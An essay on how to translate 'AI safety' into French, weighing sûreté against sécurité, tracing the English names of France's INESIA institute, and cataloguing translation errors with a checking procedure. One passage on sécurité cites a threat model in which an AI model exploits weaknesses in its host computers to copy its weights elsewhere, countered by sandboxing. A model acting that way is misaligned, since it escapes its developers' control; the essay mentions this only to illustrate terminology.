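France's official terms for other fields support two different translations of AI safety. It would be *sécurité de l'IA* by analogy with FranceTerme's industrial terms, but *sûreté de l'IA* by analogy with the official nuclear vocabulary. Both sets of terms are equally official, so choosing between them means deciding whether an AI model is more like a factory or a nuclear reactor. The terminologists did not write their definitions to answer that question.

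The Quebec office's general guidance treats *sûreté* and *sécurité* as synonyms, so a translator can use either for AI. A translator working on self-driving cars should follow the office's stricter entry for intelligent transport systems, but extending that entry to chatbots would be risky.

### Arguments for sûreté

The best reason to use sûreté for AI safety is that it leaves sécurité free to mean security. Computer specialists already use sécurité for protection against hackers and are unlikely to stop. If AI safety were called sûreté de l'IA, a company could have an équipe de sûreté to test whether its models behave dangerously and an équipe de sécurité to stop people from stealing them. With METR's French wording, both teams would be called the équipe de sécurité.

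The IAEA's usage also supports translating "AI safety" as "sûreté de l'IA". The agency already translates "safety and security" as "sûreté et sécurité", in the same order. Its definition of sûreté, which covers harm from radiation whatever the cause, suits AI better than the one in French law. If sûreté de l'IA similarly meant protection against harm from AI whatever the cause, it could include fraud and biological attacks, as it does on the cover of Bengio's report.

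The drawback of this solution is that a broad sûreté overlaps with sécurité. For example, a criminal who tricks a chatbot into helping with a fraud is both attacking the system and using it to harm someone else. Writers would have to say which noun applies or accept that both do.

Engineers may also like the link with sûreté de fonctionnement, since justified trust is a large part of what people want from AI. But sûreté de fonctionnement covers availability and reliability, which AI safety usually doesn't cover. For example, a chatbot that is often offline has poor sûreté de fonctionnement, but that doesn't make it unsafe.

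Readers in aviation and shipping are more likely to misunderstand sûreté. Suppose an airport buys an AI model to look for weapons in X-ray images, and the supplier provides an "évaluation de sûreté". The supplier may have tested whether the model fails in dangerous ways, but the airport's staff would probably expect a test of whether it catches people who try to smuggle weapons. Readers at a nuclear power station would be more likely to understand the supplier's meaning. Since companies sell the same general-purpose models to both industries, the supplier would need to define the word either way.

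### Arguments for sécurité

Sécurité is more common than sûreté in everyday French, so the public can understand "sécurité de l'IA" without knowing any sector's conventions. Outside nuclear French, it is also widely used to mean safety, including in aviation, in the industrial terms on FranceTerme and in sécurité fonctionnelle (functional safety).

Sécurité is also broad enough to cover both malicious use and malfunctions, which Bengio's interim report treats together, without further explanation. French nuclear law sets a precedent by using sécurité nucléaire in a broad sense. CeSIA, INESIA, the Canadian institute and the Paris Call all have sécurité in their names, so using the same word makes them easier for readers to find.

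AI systems may also make the boundary between safety and security harder to draw. METR's template includes the case of a model that finds weaknesses in the computers where it runs and copies its weights elsewhere. Its security chapter lists measures against insider threats, including threats from the models themselves. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. As with the warehouse agent, there is no hostile person, but the company needs defences that it would use against one. A translator who uses one broad noun doesn't have to decide whether this is a matter of safety or security.

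The breadth of "sécurité" becomes a disadvantage when safety and security conflict. Suppose a company considers giving outside researchers full access to a model's weights. The researchers might discover dangerous behaviour that the company's staff had missed, which would improve safety. But giving more people access would weaken security by making the weights easier to steal. An instruction to "renforcer la sécurité du modèle" could be a reason to grant the researchers access or to refuse it.

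Laprie and Deswarte's compounds would remove the ambiguity. The company could write that access improves sécurité-innocuité and weakens sécurité-confidentialité. These terms are precise but cumbersome, and few people outside computer engineering know them. "Sûreté" and "sécurité" are easier to read, but the writer must define them first because their meanings vary by industry.

Sécurité is the better choice for a title or an institution's name, where there is no room for a definition and the subject usually includes both accidents and attacks. Sûreté is more useful in a technical document that has to distinguish between them. Because "AI safety" in English often includes misuse, the writer of such a document still has to decide whether fraud committed with a voice-cloning model belongs under sûreté, sécurité or both.

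## France's AI evaluation institute and its English names

The French government launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025 to evaluate AI systems and study their risks. Its members translate the "sécurité" in its name as "security", while other writers describe it as France's AI safety institute. The French word can mean safety, security or both together.

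### Four members and no legal personality

INESIA brings together four existing public bodies, according to LNE (2025), which is one of them:

- ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information), the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national institute for computer science;
- LNE (Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais), the national measurement and testing laboratory;
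- PEReN (Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique), a group of technical experts who help the state regulate digital services.

Two other parts of the French state lead the institute: the Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale (SGDSN), which coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister, and the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's directorate for business. France 2030, a state investment plan, also supports INESIA.

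INESIA has no legal personality, as Fabien Le Voyer, the director of Inria's AI programme, explains in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (Inria, 2025). A body without legal personality generally cannot employ people, sign contracts or own equipment in its own name, so INESIA's members have to do these things themselves. Le Voyer describes INESIA as a way for them to follow a common strategy. They had already worked together on AI evaluation for more than a year.

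The members also publish joint work under their own names, which makes it harder to tell what INESIA itself has done.

### Évaluation before sécurité

French plans for such an institute began with evaluation. The think tank Institut Montaigne called for a French centre to evaluate AI in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), published a year before INESIA's launch. In May 2024 Inria and LNE signed an agreement to set up a programme called "AI Evaluation" (LNE, 2024). An evaluation centre would carry out research, experiments and checks, and would help France apply the EU's rules on AI.

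Before INESIA existed, staff at the non-profit CeSIA wrote in *Announcing CeSIA* that they expected LNE to set up a national organisation for AI evaluation. They thought this organisation would be the "closest equivalent" of an AI Safety Institute.

It is unclear why the government added sécurité to the name. SGDSN and ANSSI both have the word in their names, where it means security, so one of them may have suggested it. Or officials may have translated "AI Safety Institute", the name of the British and American bodies at the time, and put évaluation in front.

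Officials could have used sûreté, as the Institut Montaigne had for the foreign institutes, without changing the acronym, because both nouns begin with S. But their choice of sécurité, the more common noun, does not mean that they were thinking of attacks.

The word *de* is ambiguous too. It can introduce what needs protection, as in *la sécurité des enfants* (children's safety), or the source of danger, as in *la sécurité des jouets* (toy safety). In ANSSI's name, *la sécurité des systèmes d'information* has the first meaning, since the agency protects computer systems from hackers. The same construction in INESIA's name, *la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, could mean either protecting AI systems from people or protecting people from AI systems.

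### Evidence for "security"

The best evidence for "security" is INESIA's official purpose. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) quotes in English from the economy ministry's founding press release, which states the aim as "guaranteeing national security in this field". LNE also describes the institute as dedicated to national security in AI and to public trust.

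"National security" is certainly the right translation of sécurité nationale, but it is a fixed phrase, and sécurité on its own can be broader.

SGDSN's role also supports "security". The organisation chart in its *Rapport d'activité 2024* includes units for non-proliferation, exports of war material and the protection of secrets, and a service that deals with foreign interference online. These units mostly deal with hostile states, criminals and spies. SGDSN would have been an odd choice to lead the work if France had wanted only to stop chatbots from giving bad medical advice.

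The same chart places ANSSI inside SGDSN, so ANSSI's membership and SGDSN's leadership are not independent signs that the government had security in mind. The other leader, DGE, deals with business, and the other three members are not security agencies.

INESIA's early work included cybersecurity. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release from 12 February, describes the agency's recent work on AI and cybersecurity with French and foreign partners. Inria, LNE and PEReN co-signed the resulting analysis of cyber risks. Le Voyer told Inria's interviewer that Inria had contributed to a report on these risks through INESIA. A report on the launch by the diplomatic news site InDiplomacy (2025) also mentions French cybersecurity datasets for a joint testing exercise.

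This work is weak evidence about the name. ANSSI published its release 12 days after INESIA's launch and described work from the previous few months, so the analysis must have begun before the institute existed. ANSSI would also have studied cybersecurity whatever the institute was called.

### Evidence for "safety"

INESIA represents France in the international network of AI Safety Institutes, whose other members at the launch included Britain, Canada, Japan and Kenya. The founding release links the institute to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which governments committed to "safe, innovative and inclusive AI".

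LNE describes the network's purpose as promoting "safety, inclusivity and trust in AI", while Campus France writes "security, inclusiveness and trust in AI". Both probably translate the same French phrase, whose first noun is sécurité. "Safety" is the better translation, because "safe" and "inclusive" also appear together in the declaration's title.

Le Voyer's comparison of INESIA with the other institutes is more informative. He told Inria's interviewer that INESIA has "a major difference", because it does not deal only with "the security challenges of AI". This implies that the other institutes do deal only with those challenges. He had just mentioned biases as a subject of their joint experiments, and a biased model can harm people without any attacker, so "security" here must mean something close to AI safety in the broad English sense.

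The English text of the interview is probably a translation, since it gives the French abbreviation "RIA" as another name for the EU's AI Act and, according to a note, first appeared on Inria's main site. Le Voyer probably used sécurité, which the translator turned into "security" even though the comparison was with *Safety* Institutes.

Before joining INESIA, Inria also had links with AI safety. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes' collaboration* describes a partnership with Inria to advance "AI safety research".

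Others soon grouped INESIA with the safety institutes. On 11 February 2025, CeSIA and Sorbonne University held a summit event on the role of these institutes. In *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* (2025), SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, listed INESIA among the "national institutes for AI safety" due to take part, but warned that the French and EU participants might change.

Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) fits this classification less well, because it describes INESIA as "une première en Europe". Britain had opened its AI Safety Institute more than a year earlier, in November 2023. The description is correct only if "Europe" means the EU, or if the government considered INESIA a new kind of institute. The first explanation is simpler, since French politicians often use "Europe" to mean the EU, so the phrase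 is only weak evidence against the "safety" classification.

### The umbrella sense in INESIA's missions

Accounts of INESIA's missions all include evaluation and regulation but differ on the rest. The table compares lists from two members with one from AEGE's *Bulletin de veille cyber* (2025), a French digest of cybersecurity news.

| Source | Evaluation | Regulation | Other mission |
|---|---|---|---|
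| LNE | reliability and performance of AI models | support for regulation | securing advanced models |
| AEGE | performance of models | support for regulation | analysing risks from AI |
| Inria | performance and reliability of AI systems | help for the regulator in applying the AI Act | a research programme on evaluation |

Sécurité presumably belongs mainly in the last column. "Securing" a model suggests adding protection, such as stronger controls on who can copy its weights. Analysing risks from AI is broader. An evaluator might discover that a model gives dangerous medical advice, or that it helps criminals write convincing scams, and report both without changing the model. The first is a safety problem and the second involves deliberate misuse, so the umbrella sense of sécurité best fits AEGE's version.

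The AI Act extends INESIA's work. According to Inria, the institute will provide measurements and test methods for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. It will study ordinary AI systems that the Act regulates as well as the generative and advanced models that other institutes concentrate on.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that looks for tumours in scans. A safety test might measure how often the system misses a tumour in a blurred image. A security test might check whether somebody could alter a scan so that the system overlooked a tumour. A third test might measure how well doctors understand the system's results. The hospital needs all three, and all fall within the work that Le Voyer describes. The founding release also mentions medicine, education, industry and information as sensitive sectors.

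LNE, one of the institute's members, has specialised in AI measurement for more than 15 years. It has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including systems that process language and images and systems for robots. Testing whether a robot notices a person in its path concerns safety, but LNE could also test how well the same robot resists an attack.

PEReN's main work doesn't closely fit either "safety" or "security". The table of contents of its *Rapport d'activité 2023* lists help with drafting and applying rules, technical tools for other public bodies, research, and growing work on generative AI. PEReN's membership in the institute supports the regulatory mission but is little evidence of what sécurité means.

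Some of INESIA's projects don't concern sécurité in any sense. Inria planned a public ranking of language models with LNE, the AI company Hugging Face and other partners, using new tests in French. One test used questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. The ranking fits the word évaluation in the institute's name rather than sécurité, because a model that got a history question wrong would not usually endanger anyone.

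The government also presented INESIA as a means to "créer la confiance" (create trust). InDiplomacy reported that Clara Chappaz, then the minister responsible for AI, said at the launch that the institute would help people use AI "in confidence". This aim is close to sûreté de fonctionnement, which depends on justified trust. It also requires reliable evaluation, because reassuring people about a dangerous system would increase their trust without justifying it.

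### Inria's 2026 programme

The main recent development is Inria's research programme *Évaluation de l'IA*, which was announced on 22 September 2026, according to LaLIST. The programme is part of France 2030 and of Inria's work as a national agency for digital research programmes. Its subtitle describes it as "une feuille de route scientifique" (a scientific roadmap) for "l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle", a phrase also used in INESIA's name.

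The programme probably continues the work that Inria and LNE began planning in a 2024 agreement, which also used the title "AI Evaluation". In February 2025, Le Voyer expected Inria to lead INESIA's research programme through the same national agency. But LaLIST's short notice does not mention INESIA, so the connection is an inference.

The notice also does not specify whether the programme's sécurité, which it pairs with fiabilité (reliability), includes resistance to attacks. "Safety and reliability" sounds natural in English but could wrongly exclude work on attacks, while "security and reliability" could exclude work on models that are dangerous without an attacker. If the programme covers both, "safety, security and reliability" is a better translation, but a translator should check its research topics first.

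### Names and descriptions in English

The English names that INESIA's members give it all contain "Security", while "safety" appears mostly when writers explain what kind of institute it is. The table gives examples, including one from a law firm's article in *The AI Race* (De Giovanni, 2025).

| Source | English name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| LNE | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | part of the network of AI Safety Institutes |
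| Inria | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI | France's contribution to the network of AI Safety Institutes |
| InDiplomacy | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | an institute for governance and reducing risks |
| De Giovanni | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence | "AI safety institute" and "national institute for AI security" |
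| SCAI | INESIA, with no translation | one of the "national institutes for AI safety" |

Translators of the institute's name often render sécurité as "security", the English word that looks like it. People describing the institute use the English term for its foreign counterparts, which in early 2025 was usually "AI safety institutes". De Giovanni does both within two paragraphs, and so calls the same body an institute for "security" and for "safety".

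French officials also chose "security" in the English version of another AI text from the same month. France 2030's press release *Découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* (2025) mentions "sécurité des systèmes IA". The government's English version describes a ranking of the "security of AI systems", which is meant to guide decisions in high-risk environments. People working there would want to know whether a system fails dangerously as well as whether an attacker could get into it. The translator may have chosen "security" out of habit, and the same could be true of INESIA's English names.

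*Announcing CeSIA* gives the non-profit's English name as the French Center for AI Safety, translating "sécurité de l'IA" as "AI safety". Some descriptions of INESIA translate the same phrase as "AI security". CeSIA wrote its post for English speakers who already used the term "AI safety", so its staff had a good reason to avoid "security".

The English names the two members use for the institute also differ slightly. In Inria's version, "of AI" clearly applies to both evaluation and security. In LNE's version, a reader could think "AI" describes only "Evaluation" and that the institute also deals with security in general. Somebody who searches for one exact name may miss documents that use the other. Including the acronym INESIA, which stays the same in English, solves this problem.

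France's statutes are in French only, so they cannot establish an English name for INESIA as Canada's bilingual statutes do for Canadian bodies. A translator should probably use LNE's version, since LNE is a member of INESIA and other English texts already use that version. The translator can explain that INESIA evaluates AI systems for both safety and security. "France's AI safety institute" is acceptable as a description in an article about similar bodies, but capital letters would make it look like an official name.

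### A network without "safety" in its name

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, within weeks of INESIA's launch, and kept the acronym AISI. Some observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would no longer work on ethical issues such as biased algorithms.

INESIA could change its priorities in a similar way without a new French name. If the government decided that the institute should stop studying biased or unreliable models and concentrate on hackers and weapons, "sécurité" would still be accurate, and only the English description "AI safety institute" would look out of date. French readers would have to look for the change in INESIA's missions and published work.

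Once the network's British member became the AI Security Institute, belonging to the network no longer showed that "safety" was the right word for a particular institute, including INESIA. Membership still showed that governments wanted these bodies to work together on evaluating advanced AI.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute coordinates it. Of the two main nouns in INESIA's name, only évaluation has an equivalent in the network's new name, and it has caused translators far less trouble than sécurité.

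Some of these institutes still have "Safety" in their English names. Canada's does, and Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, a month before the network changed its name. An English text can still compare INESIA with AI safety institutes, but it should not say that INESIA now belongs to a network with that name.

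## How translation errors arise and how to catch them

Errors with sûreté and sécurité are easy to miss because the sentence can still read well. They arise in five main ways. The translator may pick the English word that looks like the French one, apply one industry's rule to another, merge "safety" and "security" into a single French noun, translate a phrase back into the language it came from, or change words partway through a document.

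### Why no fixed rule works

Translators can't rely on one pairing everywhere. The nuclear rule, as the IAEA applies it, is to translate sûreté as "safety" and sécurité as "security", but the aviation rule is the reverse. The table shows the result of applying both rules to each French noun, once in an IAEA text and once in an ICAO text.

| Test item | Correct English | Nuclear rule | Aviation rule |
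|---|---|---|---|
| sûreté in an IAEA text | safety | right | wrong |
| sécurité in an IAEA text | security | right | wrong |
| sûreté in an ICAO text | security | wrong | right |
| sécurité in an ICAO text | safety | wrong | right |
| Score | | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |

Other fixed rules, including "always write security", do no better. The correct translation of each noun differs between IAEA and ICAO texts, so a rule that always translates a noun the same way is right in only one of the two. Across both nouns, any such rule gets two out of four translations right, which is also the average a translator would get by tossing a coin for each.

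These mistakes would tend to occur when translators change fields. Someone who translates only IAEA documents can follow the nuclear rule correctly for years and then get both nouns wrong in a first job for an airport.

The rules look even worse when the test includes the two nouns from French nuclear law. The nuclear rule then gets three out of six right, and the aviation rule gets two. Neither rule can translate sécurité nucléaire correctly, because the legal term covers both accidents and malicious acts.

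### Look-alike translation

Look-alike translation is the simplest of the five errors. The translator reads sécurité and writes "security". The sentence is still grammatical, so nobody has an obvious reason to check it.

This is probably how Canada's minister of innovation, science and industry came to announce a "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". A proofreader who knew no French could have caught the error, because in the same Government of Canada release Stephen Toope, the head of the research organisation CIFAR, looks forward to "world-leading research on AI safety".

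The English word that looks most like sûreté is "surety", but it doesn't help here because it is a legal term for a guarantee or for a person who answers for someone else's debt. A translator who has already used "security" for sécurité will therefore tend to translate sûreté as "safety", the remaining word, especially since the adjective sûr often means "safe".

Translators who pair look-alike words, *sûreté* with "safety" and *sécurité* with "security", follow the nuclear rule even if they have never read a nuclear document. This causes few errors in an IAEA text but gets both nouns wrong in an ICAO text.

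### One sector's rule in another sector

*Companies facing malicious acts* (Fontaine, 2016), an article about attacks on factories, provides the clearest example of a rule applied in the wrong place. Fontaine, who worked at INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, wrote it for the publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur. At industrial sites, French usually follows the FranceTerme convention, which uses sécurité for accidents and sûreté for malicious acts.

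The glossary in the English version has an entry correctly headed "Sûreté ; security", but the definition below it uses the word "safety" instead. According to this definition, "safety" in the article means protecting people, property and economic assets against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in the phrase "nuclear safety".

The definition makes sense with the French nouns put back. Fontaine presumably wrote that sûreté meant protection against malicious acts except in sûreté nucléaire, where it means accident prevention, which was a helpful warning to French readers. The translator used "safety" throughout, which is correct only for the exception. English readers therefore learn, wrongly, that "safety" means protection against malicious acts everywhere except in nuclear safety.

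The same substitution affects other parts of the article. The table gives three passages with their probable French wording, inferred from the glossary and the usual industrial terms.

| English version | Probable French | Better English |
|---|---|---|
| "the integration of safety into industrial safety" | l'intégration de la sûreté dans la sécurité industrielle | the integration of security into industrial safety |
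| a "safety culture" along the lines of the safety culture | une culture de sûreté, on the model of the culture de sécurité | a security culture on the model of the safety culture |
| a new "industrial safety" issue, after attacks on two sites | sûreté industrielle | industrial security |

The first passage, from Fontaine's conclusion, matters to his argument. He thinks companies can strengthen a site's physical protection almost immediately, but must do so in a way that is consistent with production and industrial safety. Checking the integrity of the people who work there will take longer, and changing the culture will take longest. The English version uses "safety" for both physical protection and industrial safety, so he seems to be proposing to add safety to safety.

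A reader cannot tell from the English alone whether the translator knew the nuclear rule or chose "safety" by elimination, but the correction is the same either way.

Writers can also mistakenly apply a sector's French usage to English. Codra's *Safety-Security*, an English web page from a French software company, correctly explains that safety concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate acts. It then states that the terminology "inverts" in the nuclear, defence and space sectors. The French nouns do invert in nuclear usage, but in English, nuclear engineers use "safety" and "security" in the ordinary way. A reader who believed the page might expect a nuclear safety inspector to check for protection against theft rather than accidents.

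Another sentence on the page has lost its subjects: "In private security, targets malicious acts and targets accidents." The missing words are almost certainly sûreté and sécurité, which must have dropped out when the page was translated or put online. An English version of a text about these French words has to keep them in French.

### Two English words, one French word

Translation into French sometimes loses the distinction between safety and security. A translator can render "safety and security" as "sûreté et sécurité" or just as sécurité, which is broad enough for both. The shorter version is good French, but someone who later translates it into English has to guess whether sécurité meant safety, security or both.

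This probably happened to the aims of the international network that INESIA joined. At its launch in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called for cooperation to promote "AI safety, security, inclusivity, and trust". The English accounts by LNE and by Campus France, the agency that promotes study in France, each list only three aims. Campus France has "security" but not "safety", and LNE has "safety" but not "security".

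Campus France was quoting the economy ministry's French announcement of the institute. Either the ministry used one noun for both "safety" and "security", or it used two and Campus France's translator left one out. The first is more likely because LNE's list also has three items. If the ministry had used two nouns, both translators would have had to leave one out independently.

The ministry may instead have taken its wording from the Seoul Declaration, which its announcement cited and which has "safe" but not "secure" in its title. If so, there was no merger. A merger is therefore only probable, even though the English words certainly differ.

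The English original is also somewhat inconsistent in scope. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes uses "AI safety" alone for its whole field of research, testing and guidance, but places "security" beside it in the list of aims, where "safety" presumably has a narrower meaning. A French translator could reasonably use sécurité for the whole field and "sûreté et sécurité" for the pair, but would need to explain the choice.

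### Back-translation

Back-translation is translating a text into another language and then back. It often happens by accident, when a journalist or official translates into English a French account of something that was originally in English.

The English version of a topic page by the French news site ActuIA, ActuIA's *security*, contains an example. It refers to the "international AI security report" that Yoshua Bengio led, although the report's English title has "Safety". The error probably arose in three steps:

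1. The experts published the report in English, with "AI Safety" in its title.
2. A French writer described it as a report on sécurité de l'IA. This phrase is close to the interim report's French title, and METR's translation uses it too.
3. Somebody translated the French description into English without recognising it as a title, and sécurité became "security".

Someone who started from the official French title of January 2025, which has sûreté, would have been more likely to end up with "safety".

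ActuIA's definition of AI security covers protection from threats and malicious uses as well as the reliability of results, and the next lines add bias and failures. Its summary of the report also mentions malfunctions and economic and social effects. However, the word "security" and the definition's opening focus on threats suggest a report about hackers. The French page probably used sécurité in a broad sense throughout, which the English word "security" does not convey well.

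Translators can also use back-translation as a test. One person translates a text into French, another translates it back without seeing the original, and they compare the two English versions. If "safety and security" comes back as "security", the French has lost the distinction.

Back-translation can miss an error if both translators make the same mistake. For example, a translator might follow nuclear usage in an airport manual and turn "runway safety" into "sûreté de la piste". A colleague who also follows nuclear usage would turn it back into "runway safety". The two English versions would match, but staff at a French airport would understand the French phrase as runway security. The second translator therefore needs to know the sector's usage as well as the language.

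### Inconsistency within a document

A translator can also get these terms right in one paragraph and wrong in the next. This inconsistency takes two forms, which mislead readers in different ways.

In the first form of error, one French term becomes two English ones. The English version of Fontaine's article has a section headed "Global safety", but the text below it is about "global security", Fontaine's term for an idea that the academic Yves Roucaute introduced in France. The French for both is presumably sécurité globale. The glossary also uses "global security" and includes economic, health, computer, air, maritime and civil security under it. Readers of the English version may look for a difference between the two terms that the author never intended.

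In the second form of error, one English term is used for two French terms. Fontaine's introduction first describes "industrial safety" as a field in which France has often led Europe, with an integrated approach to preventing pollution and risks. Two sentences later, it describes "industrial safety" as a new issue that arose from the attack on the Air Products site at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier on 26 June 2015 and malicious acts at a petrochemical plant in July. The French term was probably sécurité industrielle in the first case and sûreté industrielle in the second. A reader of the English would wonder how the same field could be both well established and new.

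Campus France's article has the first form. INESIA has one French name, but Campus France describes its purpose in several ways:

- "the assessment of the security of artificial intelligence", in the opening paragraph;
- "the evaluation and safety of AI", in the next section;
- "assessing and securing artificial intelligence", further down.

The translator's reason for using "safety" once is unknown. The same sentence mentions the Seoul Declaration on "safe" AI and ends with "national security", so the translator may have borrowed the word from the declaration or wanted to avoid repeating "security". Either way, a reader could think the institute has a safety task and a separate security task.

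The opening version also changes the grammar. Évaluation and sécurité are two separate items in INESIA's name, but "the assessment of the security" makes security the thing the institute assesses. The translation therefore leaves out its work on the performance of AI models.

Inconsistency is the easiest of these errors to find, because an editor can search an English text for "safety" and "security" and compare the results without knowing French. The same method works in French, and would have caught the old title in the running header of the January 2025 summary of Bengio's report. It does not catch errors in a document that uses the wrong term throughout.

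### A checking procedure

Five checks catch most of these errors. They start with the quickest, and a translator can stop as soon as the meaning is clear.

1. **Identify the sector.** Aviation and shipping texts use sûreté for security, and IAEA texts use it for safety. In nuclear texts the institution matters too, since French law gives sécurité a broader meaning than the IAEA does and Switzerland's inspectorate uses it for safety.
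2. **Ask what causes the harm.** Leaks, worn parts and forgotten valves point to safety, while thieves, saboteurs and hackers point to security. If the text mentions both kinds of cause, the noun may have its umbrella sense.
3. **Look for the partner word.** A writer who uses both nouns usually means to contrast them, so working out one often gives the other.
4. **Check official names.** Institutions, laws and published reports often have fixed names in both languages. A translator should copy these and not translate them again.
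5. **Keep the French in brackets when doubt remains.** "Security (sûreté)" lets a reader who knows the sector correct a mistake.

The first check needs care with businesses outside strictly regulated sectors. Guidance for company managers from IHEMI, a training institute of the French interior ministry, uses sécurité for fires, workplace accidents and faulty equipment, and sûreté for deliberate acts, as in aviation. But it also recommends a "sécurité globale" that combines the two, so even here sécurité sometimes has the umbrella sense.

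A compound can also have a different meaning from the noun alone. The *Guide pour la protection des sites SEVESO et sites industriels sensibles* is about protecting hazardous industrial sites against malicious acts, which industrial French calls sûreté. But its introduction uses "sureté de fonctionnement" (without the circumflex), the engineering term for dependability, to refer to breakdowns and accidents. A translator who knew only the industrial meaning of sûreté would translate the phrase as a kind of security. Long phrases are therefore worth looking up before their parts.

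For the second check, the SEMA framework's distinction between malicious and accidental causes is more useful than the identity of the victim. The relevant cause is the one the measure is meant to deal with. A fire door, for example, is a safety measure even if an arsonist started the fire.

The third check fails for French nuclear law, where sûreté is part of sécurité, so the two nouns are not opposites. It also fails when a text uses "sécurité et sûreté" as a stock phrase without giving either noun its own meaning, as METR's machine translation does.

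### The procedure in three sentences

The nuclear sentence is invented, in the style of a local newspaper: "L'exercice de sécurité nucléaire simulera une fuite et l'évacuation des riverains." It says an exercise will simulate a leak and the evacuation of nearby residents.

A translator who remembered only the IAEA's pairing of sécurité with "security" would translate "exercice de sécurité nucléaire" as "nuclear security exercise", and English readers would expect armed guards and intruders. That translation looks doubtful when the sentence describes a leak and does not mention an attacker. Even if sûreté does not appear nearby for comparison, the official definition in France's Environment Code resolves the doubt, because it includes civil protection after an accident in sécurité nucléaire. "Nuclear emergency exercise" is the clearest translation, and a legal text could add the French term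 in brackets.

The aviation sentence, also invented, is "L'aéroport a renforcé la sûreté de la piste après une intrusion, sans effet sur la sécurité des vols." A translator might mistakenly render sûreté de la piste as "runway safety", because that phrase is very common in English.

Under ICAO's convention, sûreté means security. The word "intrusion" supports this reading, since an intrusion usually involves someone who got in without permission. If a driver had strayed onto the runway by mistake, the event would more likely be called an incursion, ICAO's term for that type of event. Sécurité des vols also fits, because it means flight safety. The sentence therefore means that the airport has improved runway security after an intrusion, with no effect on flight safety. The translator has no official name to check and doesn't need brackets.

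AEGE reported in its bulletin on INESIA's launch that the institute would work with bodies such as Britain's AI Safety Institute and help develop standards of sécurité ("contribuera à l'élaboration de normes de sécurité").

Here the checks give conflicting results:

- AI has no settled rule. The bulletin is a digest of cybersecurity news, which suggests "security".
- The bulletin mentions risks from AI but no particular cause of harm.
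- There is no partner word, because AEGE uses only sécurité.
- The British institute's name at the time, which AEGE gives in English, suggests "safety". The English names that INESIA's own members use suggest "security".

The best translation is probably "will help to develop safety and security standards (normes de sécurité)". This may be slightly too broad, but the brackets show readers that the French uses only the word sécurité. "Security standards" would be shorter but would hide the doubt about which meaning is intended.

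Some AI sentences are easier. When Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada mentions the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, the institute's official English name shows that sécurité is translated as "Safety". The department's examples of risk in the same announcement are disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference, which are all hostile. A translator who looked only at the cause of harm would have chosen "security" and got the name wrong, so for proper names the fourth check takes priority over the second.

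### Does context resolve the ambiguity?

Context often shows which meaning the writer intended, so a sceptic could object that this is a lot of work for a small problem. A reader who sees sûreté and hijackers in the same sentence will understand that the word refers to protection from attacks, not accidents. Even in the English version of Fontaine's article, a reader who has just learned about two attacks can guess what kind of "safety" the government wanted to improve.

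The guess depends on the sentence about the attacks. According to Fontaine, the government planned to strengthen the "safety" of Seveso facilities, which hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Because these sites already have strict rules on major accidents, someone who saw that line alone, in a quotation or a search result, would naturally take it to mean accident prevention. Titles, job advertisements, tables and the names of institutions have the same problem because they come with little context.

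Even ample context can support both readings. ARCSI (2025), a French information security association, reports that Pierre-Marie Lore asked "faut-il prioriser la sûreté ou la sécurité ?" in a March 2025 talk on industrial cybersecurity. In computing, sécurité would mean protection against hackers, so sûreté would mean safety, but at industrial sites sûreté would mean protection against malicious acts and sécurité would mean safety.

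Swapping the two terms in "Should safety or security come first?" doesn't change the question, but it changes the answer. If a speaker replied "la sûreté", one translator would tell a plant to put preventing accidents first, and another would tell it to put protecting against attackers first.

Specialists sometimes define these terms for one another rather than rely on context. Clusif (2025), an association of French information security professionals, included a subsection on "Sûreté et sécurité de fonctionnement" among the working assumptions of its guide to industrial cybersecurity. Fontaine also defined sûreté for readers who already worked in industry. This is modest evidence against the idea that context makes definitions unnecessary, since technical guides also define many words that cause no trouble.

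Context also helps only readers who suspect an error. "Integration of safety into industrial safety" is odd enough to make people stop, but "International AI security report" sounds normal, so readers have no reason to look for a better word.

The objection is still a good reason not to apply all five checks to every sentence. In a long aviation manual, a translator can decide once which English word matches each French term, then check only compounds, names and any sentence where the cause of harm does not fit that choice.

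### Documented errors and documented harm

None of the errors in these examples is known to have caused harm, such as an accident, a break-in or a lost contract. The Canadian minister's quotation gave an institute the wrong name, Fontaine's English readers got a confusing definition, and Campus France's readers got several versions of one institute's purpose.

Codra makes a stronger claim, that confusing the two subjects leaves no one responsible for some risks, duplicates equipment and slows the response to incidents. This is plausible, because if the safety team thinks a fire after a break-in is a security matter and the security team thinks it is a safety matter, each may expect the other to deal with it. But Codra names no site, incident or sum of money, and it sells software meant to solve the problem.

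Its argument is also only partly about translation. Two English-speaking teams could agree on what "safety" and "security" mean and still disagree about who handles a fire that an intruder started. Better translation would not settle that disagreement, although a wrong noun in the instructions could make it worse.

Showing that a translation caused harm would take more specific evidence, such as an accident report or court judgment that traced a decision to the wrong noun. For example, a supplier might install a stronger fence because the translated contract asked for "security", when the customer wanted a backup cooling pump. Investigators would need both versions of the contract and some sign that the supplier had relied on the translation.

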